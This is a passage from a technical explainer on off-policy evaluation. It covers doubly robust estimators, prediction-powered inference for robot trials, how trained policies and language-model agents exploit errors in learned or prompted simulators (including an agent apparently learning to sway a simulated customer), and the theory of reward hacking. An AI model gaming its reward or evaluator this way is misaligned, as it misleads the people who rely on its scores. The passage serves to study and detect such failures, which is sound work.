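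Another way to reduce the noise is to trust the model's dynamics. Jiang and Li describe a variant that also removes the randomness of the next state, but it requires the ratio P̂/P, the inverse of the transition ratio. Since the analyst doesn't know P, the practical version sets this ratio to 1, so it corrects errors in the rewards but not in the transitions. For B1, where the error is entirely in the transition probability, it would return 0.6 however many fresh episodes the analyst had. The variant gave the best estimates in a test based on a charity's emails to possible donors, but the researchers had fitted the model's transitions in the same way as those of the simulator that supplied the true values.

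### When the action probabilities are estimates

The word "doubly" refers to the case where the analyst must also estimate the behaviour policy. If the analyst estimates B1's probability as 0.04 instead of 0.05, its ratio becomes 25 instead of 20, and weighted returns alone would average 0.05 × 25 × 0.3 = 0.375, which is 0.075 too high. If a model also values B1 at 0.35, which is 0.05 too high, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.35 + 0.05 × 25 × (0.3 − 0.35) = 0.2875, which is only 0.0125 too low.

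That error is the product of the 25% error in the ratio and the 0.05 error in the model. In a one-step problem, the bias is an average of such products, so it is zero if either the ratios or the model is correct. Combining the two doesn't help much when both are badly wrong. With the original model's 0.6, for example, the estimate would average 0.225, as far from the truth as the weighted returns alone.

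### Tests on policies from a model

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on policies derived from a fitted model. In Mountain Car, they fitted a model to 2,000 trajectories, computed the optimal policy in that model and mixed it with the random behaviour policy in four proportions. They estimated the value of each mixture from 5,000 separate trajectories of up to 100 steps. For all four mixtures, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than per-decision weighting, with or without self-normalising. Even a version that replaced the model's predictions with a rough constant did better than weighting most of the time. In a sailing task, the doubly robust estimator's advantage was smaller, and self-normalised weighting did equally well for two of the four mixtures.

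Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide whether to replace the behaviour policy. They used one part of the log to generate candidate policies and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on each candidate's value. If no bound was higher than the behaviour policy's value, they kept the behaviour policy. Doubly robust estimates led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, which could rarely justify a policy very different from the behaviour policy. To check that the doubly robust estimator wasn't just accepting new policies too readily, they repeated the test with candidates optimised to be as bad as possible. With 5,000 trajectories, it was at least as good as importance sampling at rejecting them.

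### Weighted doubly robust estimates and MAGIC

A doubly robust estimate can still be so noisy that it is less accurate than the model's estimate alone. Thomas and Brunskill therefore accepted some bias to reduce the noise.

Their *weighted doubly robust* estimator divides the weights at each step by their sum over the log, as in self-normalised importance sampling. For B1, the estimate is then 0.6 plus the average of r − 0.6 over the fresh B1 tries. The model's prediction of 0.6 cancels, leaving the share of those tries that succeeded. In longer problems the model still affects the estimate, because the trajectories pass through different states. The estimator is biased in small logs, but with full coverage and bounded weights it converges to the right value.

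Thomas and Brunskill compared the estimators on a 4 × 4 grid world and on two small problems, one built to favour importance weights and the other to favour the model. In ModelFail, which lasts two steps, three of the four states look identical to the agent, so a model that treats observations as states stays wrong even with unlimited data. In ModelWin, which lasts 20 steps, the transitions are random but the model can represent them exactly. In all three problems, the weighted doubly robust estimator had the lowest error of the methods that use importance weights. It was far more accurate than the model in ModelFail but far less accurate in ModelWin.

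Their second estimator, MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combined), blends the two. It starts from a series of partial corrections. With w_t for a trajectory's self-normalised weight at step t,

g_j = average of V̂(s₀) + Σ_trajectories Σ_{t=0..j} γᵗ · w_t · [ r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ]

This estimator corrects the model's errors up to step j and relies on the model after that. It equals the model's estimate when no steps are corrected and the weighted doubly robust estimate when all of them are. A larger j reduces the bias but introduces larger importance weights, which increase the variance.

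MAGIC takes a weighted average of these estimates, Σ_j x_j · g_j, with weights x_j that are non-negative and add up to 1. It chooses the x_j to minimise the estimated squared error,

(Σ_j x_j · b_j)² + Var(Σ_j x_j · g_j)

where b_j is the bias of g_j. The variances and covariances come from the log. The bias is harder to estimate, because it depends on the value the analyst is looking for. MAGIC computes a 90% confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate and takes b_j to be the distance from g_j to that interval, or zero if g_j lies inside it.

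With little data the interval is wide, so MAGIC underestimates the model's bias and gives the model more weight. This is deliberate, since variance usually causes most of the error in small logs, but it is risky when a search using the model selected the policy. Suppose 100 fresh episodes contain five B1 tries, two of which succeed. The weighted doubly robust estimate is 0.4, with an interval wide enough to include the model's estimate of 0.6. MAGIC therefore estimates the model's bias as zero. The model's estimated variance is also zero, because every episode starts in the same state, so MAGIC returns 0.6. With 10,000 fresh episodes and about 500 tries of B1, the interval would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.33, and the model would get less than 1% of the weight.

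In the tests, MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of the model and the weighted doubly robust estimator, though it fell slightly short of the model in ModelWin. A fourth problem, Hybrid, placed ModelFail before ModelWin, and MAGIC had the lowest error there. A simpler version that could blend only the two extremes did poorly, so the gain came from the partial corrections. They work well in Hybrid because the model is wrong early, when the weights are still small. If a policy reaches unfamiliar states late in a trajectory, the model's errors come where the weights are largest and MAGIC is least likely to correct them.

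### Prediction-powered inference

If the target policy had chosen the logged actions, every action ratio would be 1. In a one-step problem, the doubly robust estimate would then be the average of the model's predictions plus the average difference between real outcomes and predictions. Outside reinforcement learning, statisticians use the same form in *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For example, an astronomer estimating the share of spiral galaxies can use a vision model to classify a huge number of images, then correct the estimate with a small hand-labelled set.

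For a robot policy, the predictions are scores from simulated trials. Let Y_i be the score in real trial i, f_i the score in a simulated copy of the same trial, and f′_k the score in simulated trial k of N others. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ_k f′_k + (1/n) Σ_i (Y_i − f_i)

The second term is the *rectifier*. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials. In simulated copies of those trials it succeeds in 40, because the simulator turns ten real failures into successes. If it succeeds in 79% of 10,000 other simulated trials, the estimate is 0.79 + (30 − 40)/50 = 0.59. Its standard error is about 0.057, compared with 0.069 for the real trials alone. The simulator therefore reduces the standard error as much as about 25 extra real trials would, even though it overstates the success rate by 20 percentage points.

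With plenty of simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is close to Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n from real trials alone. The simulator therefore helps only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores. A constant error does no harm, because if the simulator scored every trial exactly 0.1 too high, the rectifier would have no variance. But if a policy exploits the simulator so thoroughly that it succeeds in every simulated trial, every f is 1, and the estimate is 1 plus the average of Y − 1, which equals the average real score. The correction removes the inflated score, but the simulator does not reduce the number of real trials needed.

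### SureSim

Saving real trials matters because robot evaluations need many of them. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies run only 20 to 40. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference to evaluating a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box.

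The method needs a simulated copy of each real trial. The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They reproduced the robot, cameras and table in ManiSkill3, a physics-based simulator. For each real starting position, they ran 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions and averaged the scores, because a single simulated trial was a poor predictor of a single real one. Real and simulated runs also used the same random seed. Trials could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, and completing the task scored 1. The additional simulated trials used objects from a public collection of more than 2,100.

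SureSim turns the estimate into a confidence interval by assigning one number to each trial set-up. For the N set-ups with only a simulated score f, that number is f. For the n set-ups that also have a real score Y, it is f + [(n+N)/n] · (Y − f). The average of all n + N numbers is an unbiased estimate of the policy's real score if the set-ups for the real trials are chosen at random from the full set.

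The interval comes from a betting argument by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For each possible value of the mean, a simulated gambler bets that the mean is something else. If the value is correct, the gambler is unlikely to multiply the initial stake by ten, so a 90% interval excludes every value for which the stake grows tenfold. The argument holds for any number of trials and requires only that the scores have known limits. A two-stage version, which is less efficient, computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the rectifier and then adds them.

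Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of moving a tomato, and π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each policy had 60 paired evaluations. They evaluated π₀ twice, first with four starting positions and then without the hardest one. The savings are relative to the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow interval without a simulator.

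| | Diffusion policy | π₀, four positions | π₀, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same trials | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

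For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated trials reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. The variance of the differences is about half that of the real scores, which would suggest saving nearly half the real trials. The actual saving is smaller, probably in part because an interval that holds for any bounded scores has to allow for rare extreme differences. More simulation can't make up for this, because the rectifier limits how narrow the interval can get. When the team reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 trials for π₀, the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000.

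With three starting positions, π₀ nearly always succeeded in reality, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. The simulator's average score was only 0.05 too low, but the differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so adding simulation gave no benefit. A control variate with an adjustable λ would avoid most of this loss by setting λ close to zero. Badithela and colleagues also tried a control-variate method from research on self-driving cars, but it has no guarantee for small samples. When they treated one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation, the method's intervals contained the true mean less often as they added simulated trials.

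SureSim's guarantee depends on drawing the real and additional objects from the same population, which the experiment could only approximate. For π₀ with four positions, the simulated average was 0.820 on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the public collection. The two-stage formula therefore gives an estimate of 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777, compared with 0.825 from the real trials. The gap may be due to chance, or the public collection may have been harder.

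The method can evaluate a policy that engineers trained in the same simulator, as long as they run the real trials after choosing the policy. But those trials have to run the target policy, and a log contains the results of the behaviour policy's actions, so it can't supply the pairs. An analyst who has only a log needs action ratios or occupancy ratios for the correction.

### Corrections for learned simulators

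Badithela and colleagues suggest trying their approach with video models that predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Suitable data are starting to appear. *PiL-World* (2026) presents a video model for two-armed robots and runs the same policy on the robot and in the model, starting from the same image and instruction. It uses these pairs to check whether the imagined runs follow the real ones, but they could also supply a rectifier. *DreamTrue* (2026) shows the need for one. It reports that other video models tend to show success after failed grasps, though it compared them with a physics simulator rather than a robot.

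The number of real trials that prediction-powered inference saves depends on the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across trials of a single policy. The usual measure of a video model's quality is the correlation between real and simulated success rates across different policies, as in *GigaWorld-1* (2026). This measure doesn't show how many trials the correction would save, because a simulator could rank ten policies perfectly without predicting which trials each policy will fail.

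*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach to precise manipulation tasks. It rebuilds real scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which learns a scene's appearance from images, and calibrates the simulated scores with a small number of paired real trials.

Control variates can also correct for a simulator's errors during training. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* applies them to the loss for a network that predicts a policy's return. For each real transition, the method resets the simulator to the same state, takes the same action and subtracts λ times the simulated loss from the real loss. It then adds back λ times the average simulated loss, estimated from many more simulated transitions and reweighted to match the states and actions in the real data. If those weights are correct, the simulator's errors affect only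 the variance of the training updates. As with the doubly robust estimator, the variance due to the randomness of the real next states remains.

A test on a simulated humanoid used a copy of the environment with altered gravity as the simulator. The corrected method was more accurate than training on real data alone at every amount of real data. With fewer than about 2,000 real samples, simply mixing real and simulated data was even more accurate, but its error then levelled off while the corrected method's error kept falling. An offline version did better than both alternatives on two tasks. It used a fixed set of real data, but the researchers could also run the behaviour policy in the simulator. A learned simulator would also have to allow resets to any logged state, which is harder when the log contains only camera images.

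## How a policy comes to exploit a model's errors

The methods described so far estimate or reduce the effect of a model's errors on a policy's value, but searching for the best policy in the model tends to increase that effect. The search picks out policies whose scores are too high, moves towards states and actions with few records, and keeps strengthening behaviour that scores well because of the errors. A policy doesn't need to be deceptive or skilled for this to happen. In the running example, it is just a list of eleven probabilities, one for A and one for each rare action.

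### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Each rare action has only five tries in the log, so it needs at least three successes to look better than A, which always pays 0.5. With a true success probability of 0.3, the chance of this for any one action is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The probability that all ten fall short is 0.837¹⁰, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one looks better than A is about 0.83. When that happens, the search returns a rare action with a predicted reward of at least 0.6 and a true reward of 0.3.

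Each action's estimate is unbiased. Averaged over all the logs the behaviour policy could have produced, the model's estimate for B1 is exactly 0.3, its true value. The bias comes from choosing an action because its estimate is high. Averaged over the same logs, the policy the search returns has a score of 0.64 but a true value of 0.33. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

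Searching over more actions makes the problem worse. With 100 rare actions and five tries of each, there is a 96% chance that the best-looking one succeeded at least four times, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.8 or more for an action whose true rate is 0.3. More data helps a great deal. With 50 tries of each of the original ten rare actions, the chance that any of them looks better than A falls to about 1%, but the behaviour policy would need about 1,000 episodes to try them that often.

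### Moving away from the log

A model's error affects a policy's score in proportion to how often the policy encounters it. If the model overrates B1 by 0.3, this adds only 0.015 to the score of the behaviour policy, which takes B1 in 5% of episodes, but it adds the full 0.3 to the score of a policy that always takes B1.

Estimates from few records are more likely to be very high or very low. Because the search picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick rare actions, even though it doesn't select for rarity itself.

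Errors also accumulate over several decisions. Suppose a task consists of ten choices like this one, each with its own records, and no choice affects the later ones. The best policy takes A every time and earns 5. The policy from the search takes an overrated rare action at about eight of the ten choices. On average, it scores 6.4 in the model but actually earns 3.3. For a policy fixed in advance, overestimates at some steps tend to cancel underestimates at others. The search prevents most of this canceling because it favors overrated actions at every step.

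In most real tasks, earlier choices also determine which states come later, so the policy can leave the logged states altogether.

### Repeating the update

In larger problems, a training algorithm changes the policy gradually. Suppose training starts from the behaviour policy, and each update multiplies every action's probability by e^v, where v is the action's simulated value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose also that B1 succeeded three times in the log, three of the other rare actions succeeded twice, and the remaining six succeeded once.

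| Updates | Probability of A | Probability of B1 | Simulated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

At first both values rise, because the policy is dropping rare actions that the model correctly rates below A. The real value peaks after about nine updates. From then on, the policy improves its simulated value mostly by moving from A to B1, and its real value falls below where it started. The simulated value keeps rising, so an engineer who watches only that number can't tell when to stop.

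Because the simulator is fixed, B1 keeps succeeding 60% of the time however often the policy tries it.

### Other reasons for a misleading score

A learned model has prediction errors whether or not anyone searches for a policy, but a policy can exploit only errors that raise its score. For example, if the logged data made a good action look bad, the model would underestimate that action, and no policy could get a high score by taking it.

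A policy can also overfit to its training episodes, for example by memorising which actions worked from a small set of starting states. Or the designers may have specified the reward badly, so that a policy earns a lot of it without doing what they wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Running the trained policy again under different conditions helps to tell these problems apart:

| Problem | New episodes in the same simulator | Real environment, same reward | Real environment, intended goal |
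|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to training episodes | Score falls | Score falls | Poor result |
| Model exploitation | Score stays high | Score falls | Poor result |
| Badly specified reward | Score stays high | Score stays high | Poor result |

If the simulator calculates the reward as well as the next state, a high score may come from an error in the predicted state, an error in the reward, or both.

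### The fireballs that never formed

The classic demonstration comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The paper uses Take Cover, a task based on the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent moves from side to side to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages above 750 over 100 consecutive games.

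Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die, and this network served as the simulator. It outputs several possible next frames with a probability for each, so it can represent distinct events, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm trained it entirely in the simulator, repeatedly varying the parameters and keeping the versions that survived longest.

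In early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber, the search found a policy whose movements kept the simulated monsters from ever firing during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements could make it disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. The simulator had learned from random play how fireballs usually behave, and the search found unusual movements for which the simulator's predictions were wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber note that such a policy usually fails in the real environment because it visits states far from the training data.

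The paper also notes that the agent's design made exploitation easier. The policy's inputs included the simulator's hidden state, the internal numbers it uses to track the game. This was like giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and the search could look for movements that changed those numbers in a useful way.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random by raising a setting called the *temperature*, τ. At a low temperature, the simulator nearly always picks the outcome it predicts is most likely. At a higher temperature, it picks unlikely outcomes more often, so fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that depends on a precise sequence of predictions therefore works less reliably. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games. The table shows average survival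 times and the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policies with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better in the real game than random play. The policy trained at 1.15 scored highest in the real game, and its real score was higher than its simulated one because the simulated game was harder. Its real score also beat the best public leaderboard score at the time, 820. At 1.30 the simulator was so difficult that the policy learned less, although its results varied less from game to game.

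The first row isn't a clean example of exploitation, though. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model never sampled the outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost any policy would have survived to the end, so the search had no useful basis for choosing among them. The result at 0.5 is so similar that it may have the same cause. The error was smaller at 1.0, where the simulator overrated the policy by 277 steps.

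The table shows that a high simulated score can be worthless. It doesn't show one simulator giving the worse of two policies a higher score, because each row also has a different simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only by playing the real game. From the simulated scores alone, they would have chosen 0.1. An analyst with only a fixed log can't run such a test.

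Added randomness also can't correct an error in the average outcome. For B1, the model predicts success with probability 0.6 and failure with probability 0.4. Raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards 0.5, but success always remains more likely than failure, so the search still chooses B1 over A.

### Language models as simulators

Engineers now also use language models to simulate environments for agents that work through text and software tools. They can give a general-purpose model a prompt that describes the tools and rules and includes the interaction so far, and have the model write what the tool would return. They can also fit a language model to recorded transitions, as with the dynamics models in earlier sections.

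The two kinds of simulator make different errors. A fitted simulator is usually most accurate where its training log has plenty of data, so the log helps show where to trust it. A prompted model relies mostly on general knowledge from its original training, so it may be wrong about the most common action in the log and right about one that nobody has tried. More logged data improves it only if the engineer puts the data in the prompt or trains the model on it.

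Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used the prompted approach in a system called Simia. They first trained agents to imitate complete interactions written by language models, then improved the agents with GRPO in an environment simulated by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At each turn, o4-mini received the tool specifications, the required response format, an example interaction and the history, and wrote a tool result or an error message. It had no access to the real data, so it made up plausible records when the agent asked for them. At the end, it judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

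For OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on tasks that used one application, then tested it on tasks that used two or three. They compared training in the simulator with training in the benchmark's real software. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
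| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, then simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The simulator gave the larger improvement, and Li and colleagues suggest this was because its feedback was more informative. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. This feedback did not match the software's, but it helped the agent learn. The same kind of training also improved results on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by talking to a simulated user and updating a database. It raised this agent's average score from 40.1 to 42.8 and another agent's from 49.3 to 51.0.

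The OfficeBench scores come from the real software, so they are evidence that training with a prompted simulator can improve an agent outside it. The advantage over training on the real software is less certain, because the published percentages fit test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the difference about two tasks in one set and three in the other. The results also don't rule out exploitation. Training lasted only 64 steps, and a policy's real score can rise at first even if it later falls, as in the calculation with B1. Comparing o4-mini's judgements of success with real outcomes as training continued would be more informative.

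### Wrong states behind correct messages

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models simulate software. They ran tools in 167 small programs, such as a system for managing investments, and selected 400 steps for which they had recorded the true result. Each model received the complete current state, the agent's action and the tool's code, and had to predict the message the agent would see and every change to the stored data. This task is easier than o4-mini's in Simia, where the model didn't have the underlying data.

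Seven prompted models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the stored data right 99–100% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell from 36–72% with one change to at most 4% with five. It was somewhat higher for certain larger updates that repeated one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering raised the range for state-changing actions only slightly, to 19–25%.

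The message was often correct even when the stored data was wrong. With five changes, GLM-5 got the message right in 90% of cases and the data right in 2%, so in at least 88% of cases the agent would have received a correct message while the stored data was wrong. An agent could come to rely on such errors. For example, if a simulator confirmed a payment but didn't reduce the account balance, an agent could learn to spend the same money twice.

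These figures probably overstate how often the models got the code's logic wrong, because Liu and colleagues counted a state as correct only if every value matched. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved values that no model could have predicted, such as the exact time of execution. The benchmark also tests only single steps and trains no agents, so it shows that exploitable errors are common, but not that agents learn to exploit them.

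Liu and colleagues also fitted a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, to 6,230 recorded transitions from other programs. It predicted the stored data correctly in 45.3% of cases overall, compared with 42.3% for the best prompted model, but in only 2% of cases with five changes.

The training data affected the kind of errors the model made. A version fitted only to actions that changed the state never produced the correct message for actions that failed or changed nothing. It tended to produce a success message instead, and some robot video models also wrongly predict success. Training an agent in such a simulator would do little to discourage actions that fail in the real software. A log of mostly successful actions could cause the same problem.

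### Learning to please a simulated user

The most direct evidence that agents exploit language-model simulators comes from *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents to handle customer requests under a company's rules. The database was real software, and the reward came from comparing its final state with the correct one. Only the customer was simulated, by prompting the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, so any errors the agent could exploit were in the customer's side of the conversation.

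Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter agent, setting the simulated customer's temperature to 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. At 0.1, the customer's replies were more predictable, and the agent received more reward and improved faster. The team then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, first with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer and then with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

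With DeepSeek-V3.2, the low-temperature agent kept its high score throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's score with GPT-4.1 stayed level or improved, and eventually passed the low-temperature agent's. Zeng and colleagues plot these results but don't give a number for the size of the fall.

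This pattern fits model exploitation better than the alternatives. The agent kept its score on new tasks with the same simulated customer, so it hadn't just memorised its training tasks. The reward depended on the database, so the agent couldn't earn it just by sounding convincing. Its score fell only when a different model played the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned phrasings that led DeepSeek-V3.2 to give extra hints or more favourable replies, but they didn't identify any in their experiment.

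The experiment shows that the agent's skill depended on a particular simulated customer. It doesn't measure how the agent would do with real people, because GPT-4.1 is also a simulator. The low-temperature agent improved for hundreds of steps before its score with GPT-4.1 declined, so a short experiment could miss such a decline. Simia's training stopped after 64 steps, though the two systems differ too much to compare their step counts directly.

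The same concern applies to LOGIGEN's main result. Reinforcement learning raised its larger agent's score on τ²-Bench from 62.7% to 79.5%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The agent trained at the higher temperature, which should have made exploitation harder. But testing with the training simulator did not reveal the low-temperature agent's decline, so a test with another model or with real customers would be stronger evidence.

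## When exploitation can and cannot be ruled out

Better simulators might have prevented the failures in Take Cover and LOGIGEN, but it isn't obvious how good a simulator must be before a search inside it is safe. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, treat this as a question about how a model ranks policies. They call two transition models *exploitable*, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

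J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The task here means the rewards, the starting states and the discount. In the running example, the model reverses the ranking of "always take A" and "always take B1", which are worth 0.5 and 0.3 in the world but 0.5 and 0.6 in the model.

### The parallel with reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had already defined reward hacking in the same form, for a setting where the dynamics are right but the reward may be wrong. Two reward functions are *hackable* if some policy is better than another under the first but worse under the second.

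Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true values are 1 and 2. This reward is hackable because it reverses the true order of the two choices. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms are reversed in this way.

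Even the second reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. Their values are 0.9 and 0 under the designer's reward, but 0.9 and 1 under the true reward. Always cleaning the attic would tie with always cleaning the kitchen in true value, so a small chance of doing nothing makes the attic policy worse, though the designer's reward still ranks it higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a reward that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

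Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the counterpart for transition models. They couldn't reuse the earlier proof unchanged, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Their theorem covers both rewards and transition models.

### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions, and the set of policies contains an open subset. If neither of the value functions J and Ĵ is constant on the set, and the two are not equivalent on it, then the set contains two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite order.

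Finiteness matters because the proof relies on a policy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The value has this form because it solves a finite set of linear equations, one for each state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous states and partial observations for future work, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a robot with continuous joint angles or a policy that sees only camera images.

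A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close to that policy's in every state. The policies that a small neural network can represent may not meet this condition, because the network may have far fewer parameters than the problem has action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, and a simplified reward is safe in only one of them.

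A value function is *constant* if every policy in the set has the same value, as in a model where actions have no effect. Two value functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically, ties included. An inaccurate model's value function can be equivalent to the true one. If the model gave all ten rare actions a success probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, a policy's rank would still depend only on how often it takes A.

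Chance variation in a log usually breaks this equivalence, even when the search gives the right answer. Suppose a luckier log had contained two successes in five tries for B1 and one in five for each of the other rare actions. The model's estimated values would be 0.4 for B1 and 0.2 for the others, and the search would correctly choose A. But the model would rank "always take B1" above a policy that chooses between A and B2 by coin toss, with estimates of 0.4 and 0.35, when their real values are 0.3 and 0.4. This pair makes the model exploitable too, although a search for the best policy would return neither.

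### The argument from gradients

At any policy, each value function has a *gradient*, the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the gradients of J and Ĵ differ in direction at all, some small change raises Ĵ and lowers J. With the luckier log, one such change moves probability to B1, mostly from B2 and slightly from A. A small step in this direction and a small step the other way give two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite order.

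The only remaining possibility is that the gradients are aligned at every policy in the open subset. A relationship of this kind between ratios of polynomials can't hold throughout a small region and fail elsewhere, so the gradients must be aligned for all policies that give every action some probability. Bhamidipaty and colleagues then show that Ĵ always rises when J rises, so the two value functions are equivalent, which the theorem has ruled out.

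A shorter argument, adapted from Skalse and colleagues, covers the set of all policies that are allowed to change over time. Suppose the model and the world have the same best policy and the same worst policy. An agent can choose between these two at random at the start and stick to its choice. Suppose also that in the model, a third policy is worth as much as choosing the best policy with 70% probability, but in the world, only as much as choosing it with 50% probability. Choosing the best policy with 60% probability is then worse than the third policy in the model but better in the world.

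### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

The problem remains even if an engineer ignores reversals among policies that no competent algorithm would return and considers only policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best. A policy strictly within that limit stays there after any sufficiently small change, so the restricted set still contains an open subset. The same is true of the set of policies that take their most probable action at least, say, 90% of the time in every state.

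The luckier log gives an example that meets both restrictions:

| Policy | Value in the model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| A with probability 0.90, B1 with 0.10 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| A with probability 0.92, B2 with 0.08 | 0.476 | 0.484 |

The order is reversed, but an engineer who picked the wrong policy would lose only 0.004.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite problem or a shortlist of trained controllers. Whether exploitation can be ruled out on such a set depends on the particular models. The running example has eleven deterministic policies, one for each action. The model learned from the luckier log ranks A first, B1 second and the other rare actions last, while in reality all the rare actions are tied below A. No pair is reversed, so this model is not exploitable on this set. The model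 learned from the original log is exploitable because it ranks B1 above A.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is another non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and then show that no corresponding result holds for transition models.

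Their counterexample has two states and two actions, with one rewarded action in each state. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third takes it in only one state. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third falls in between. All transition models are therefore equivalent on this set, which rules out a model that ranks the policies differently without a reversal.

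Every model, however wrong, ranks the three policies in this example correctly, so none is exploitable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' claim that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is therefore stronger than the example supports. Nobody has yet found general conditions on a task and a finite policy set under which a model's ranking can differ from the real one without reversing any pair.

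For a shortlist, checking the ranking directly is more useful where a trusted reference exists. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends recording the predicted and reference results for every candidate plan and checking whether the differences change which plan the planner selects.

### Every exploitation is also a reward hack

The two kinds of failure are connected, but only in one direction. Suppose π is better in the world and π′ is better in the model. Let F(s,a) and F′(s,a) be the discounted number of times that π and π′ take action a in state s in the real environment, and define a new reward

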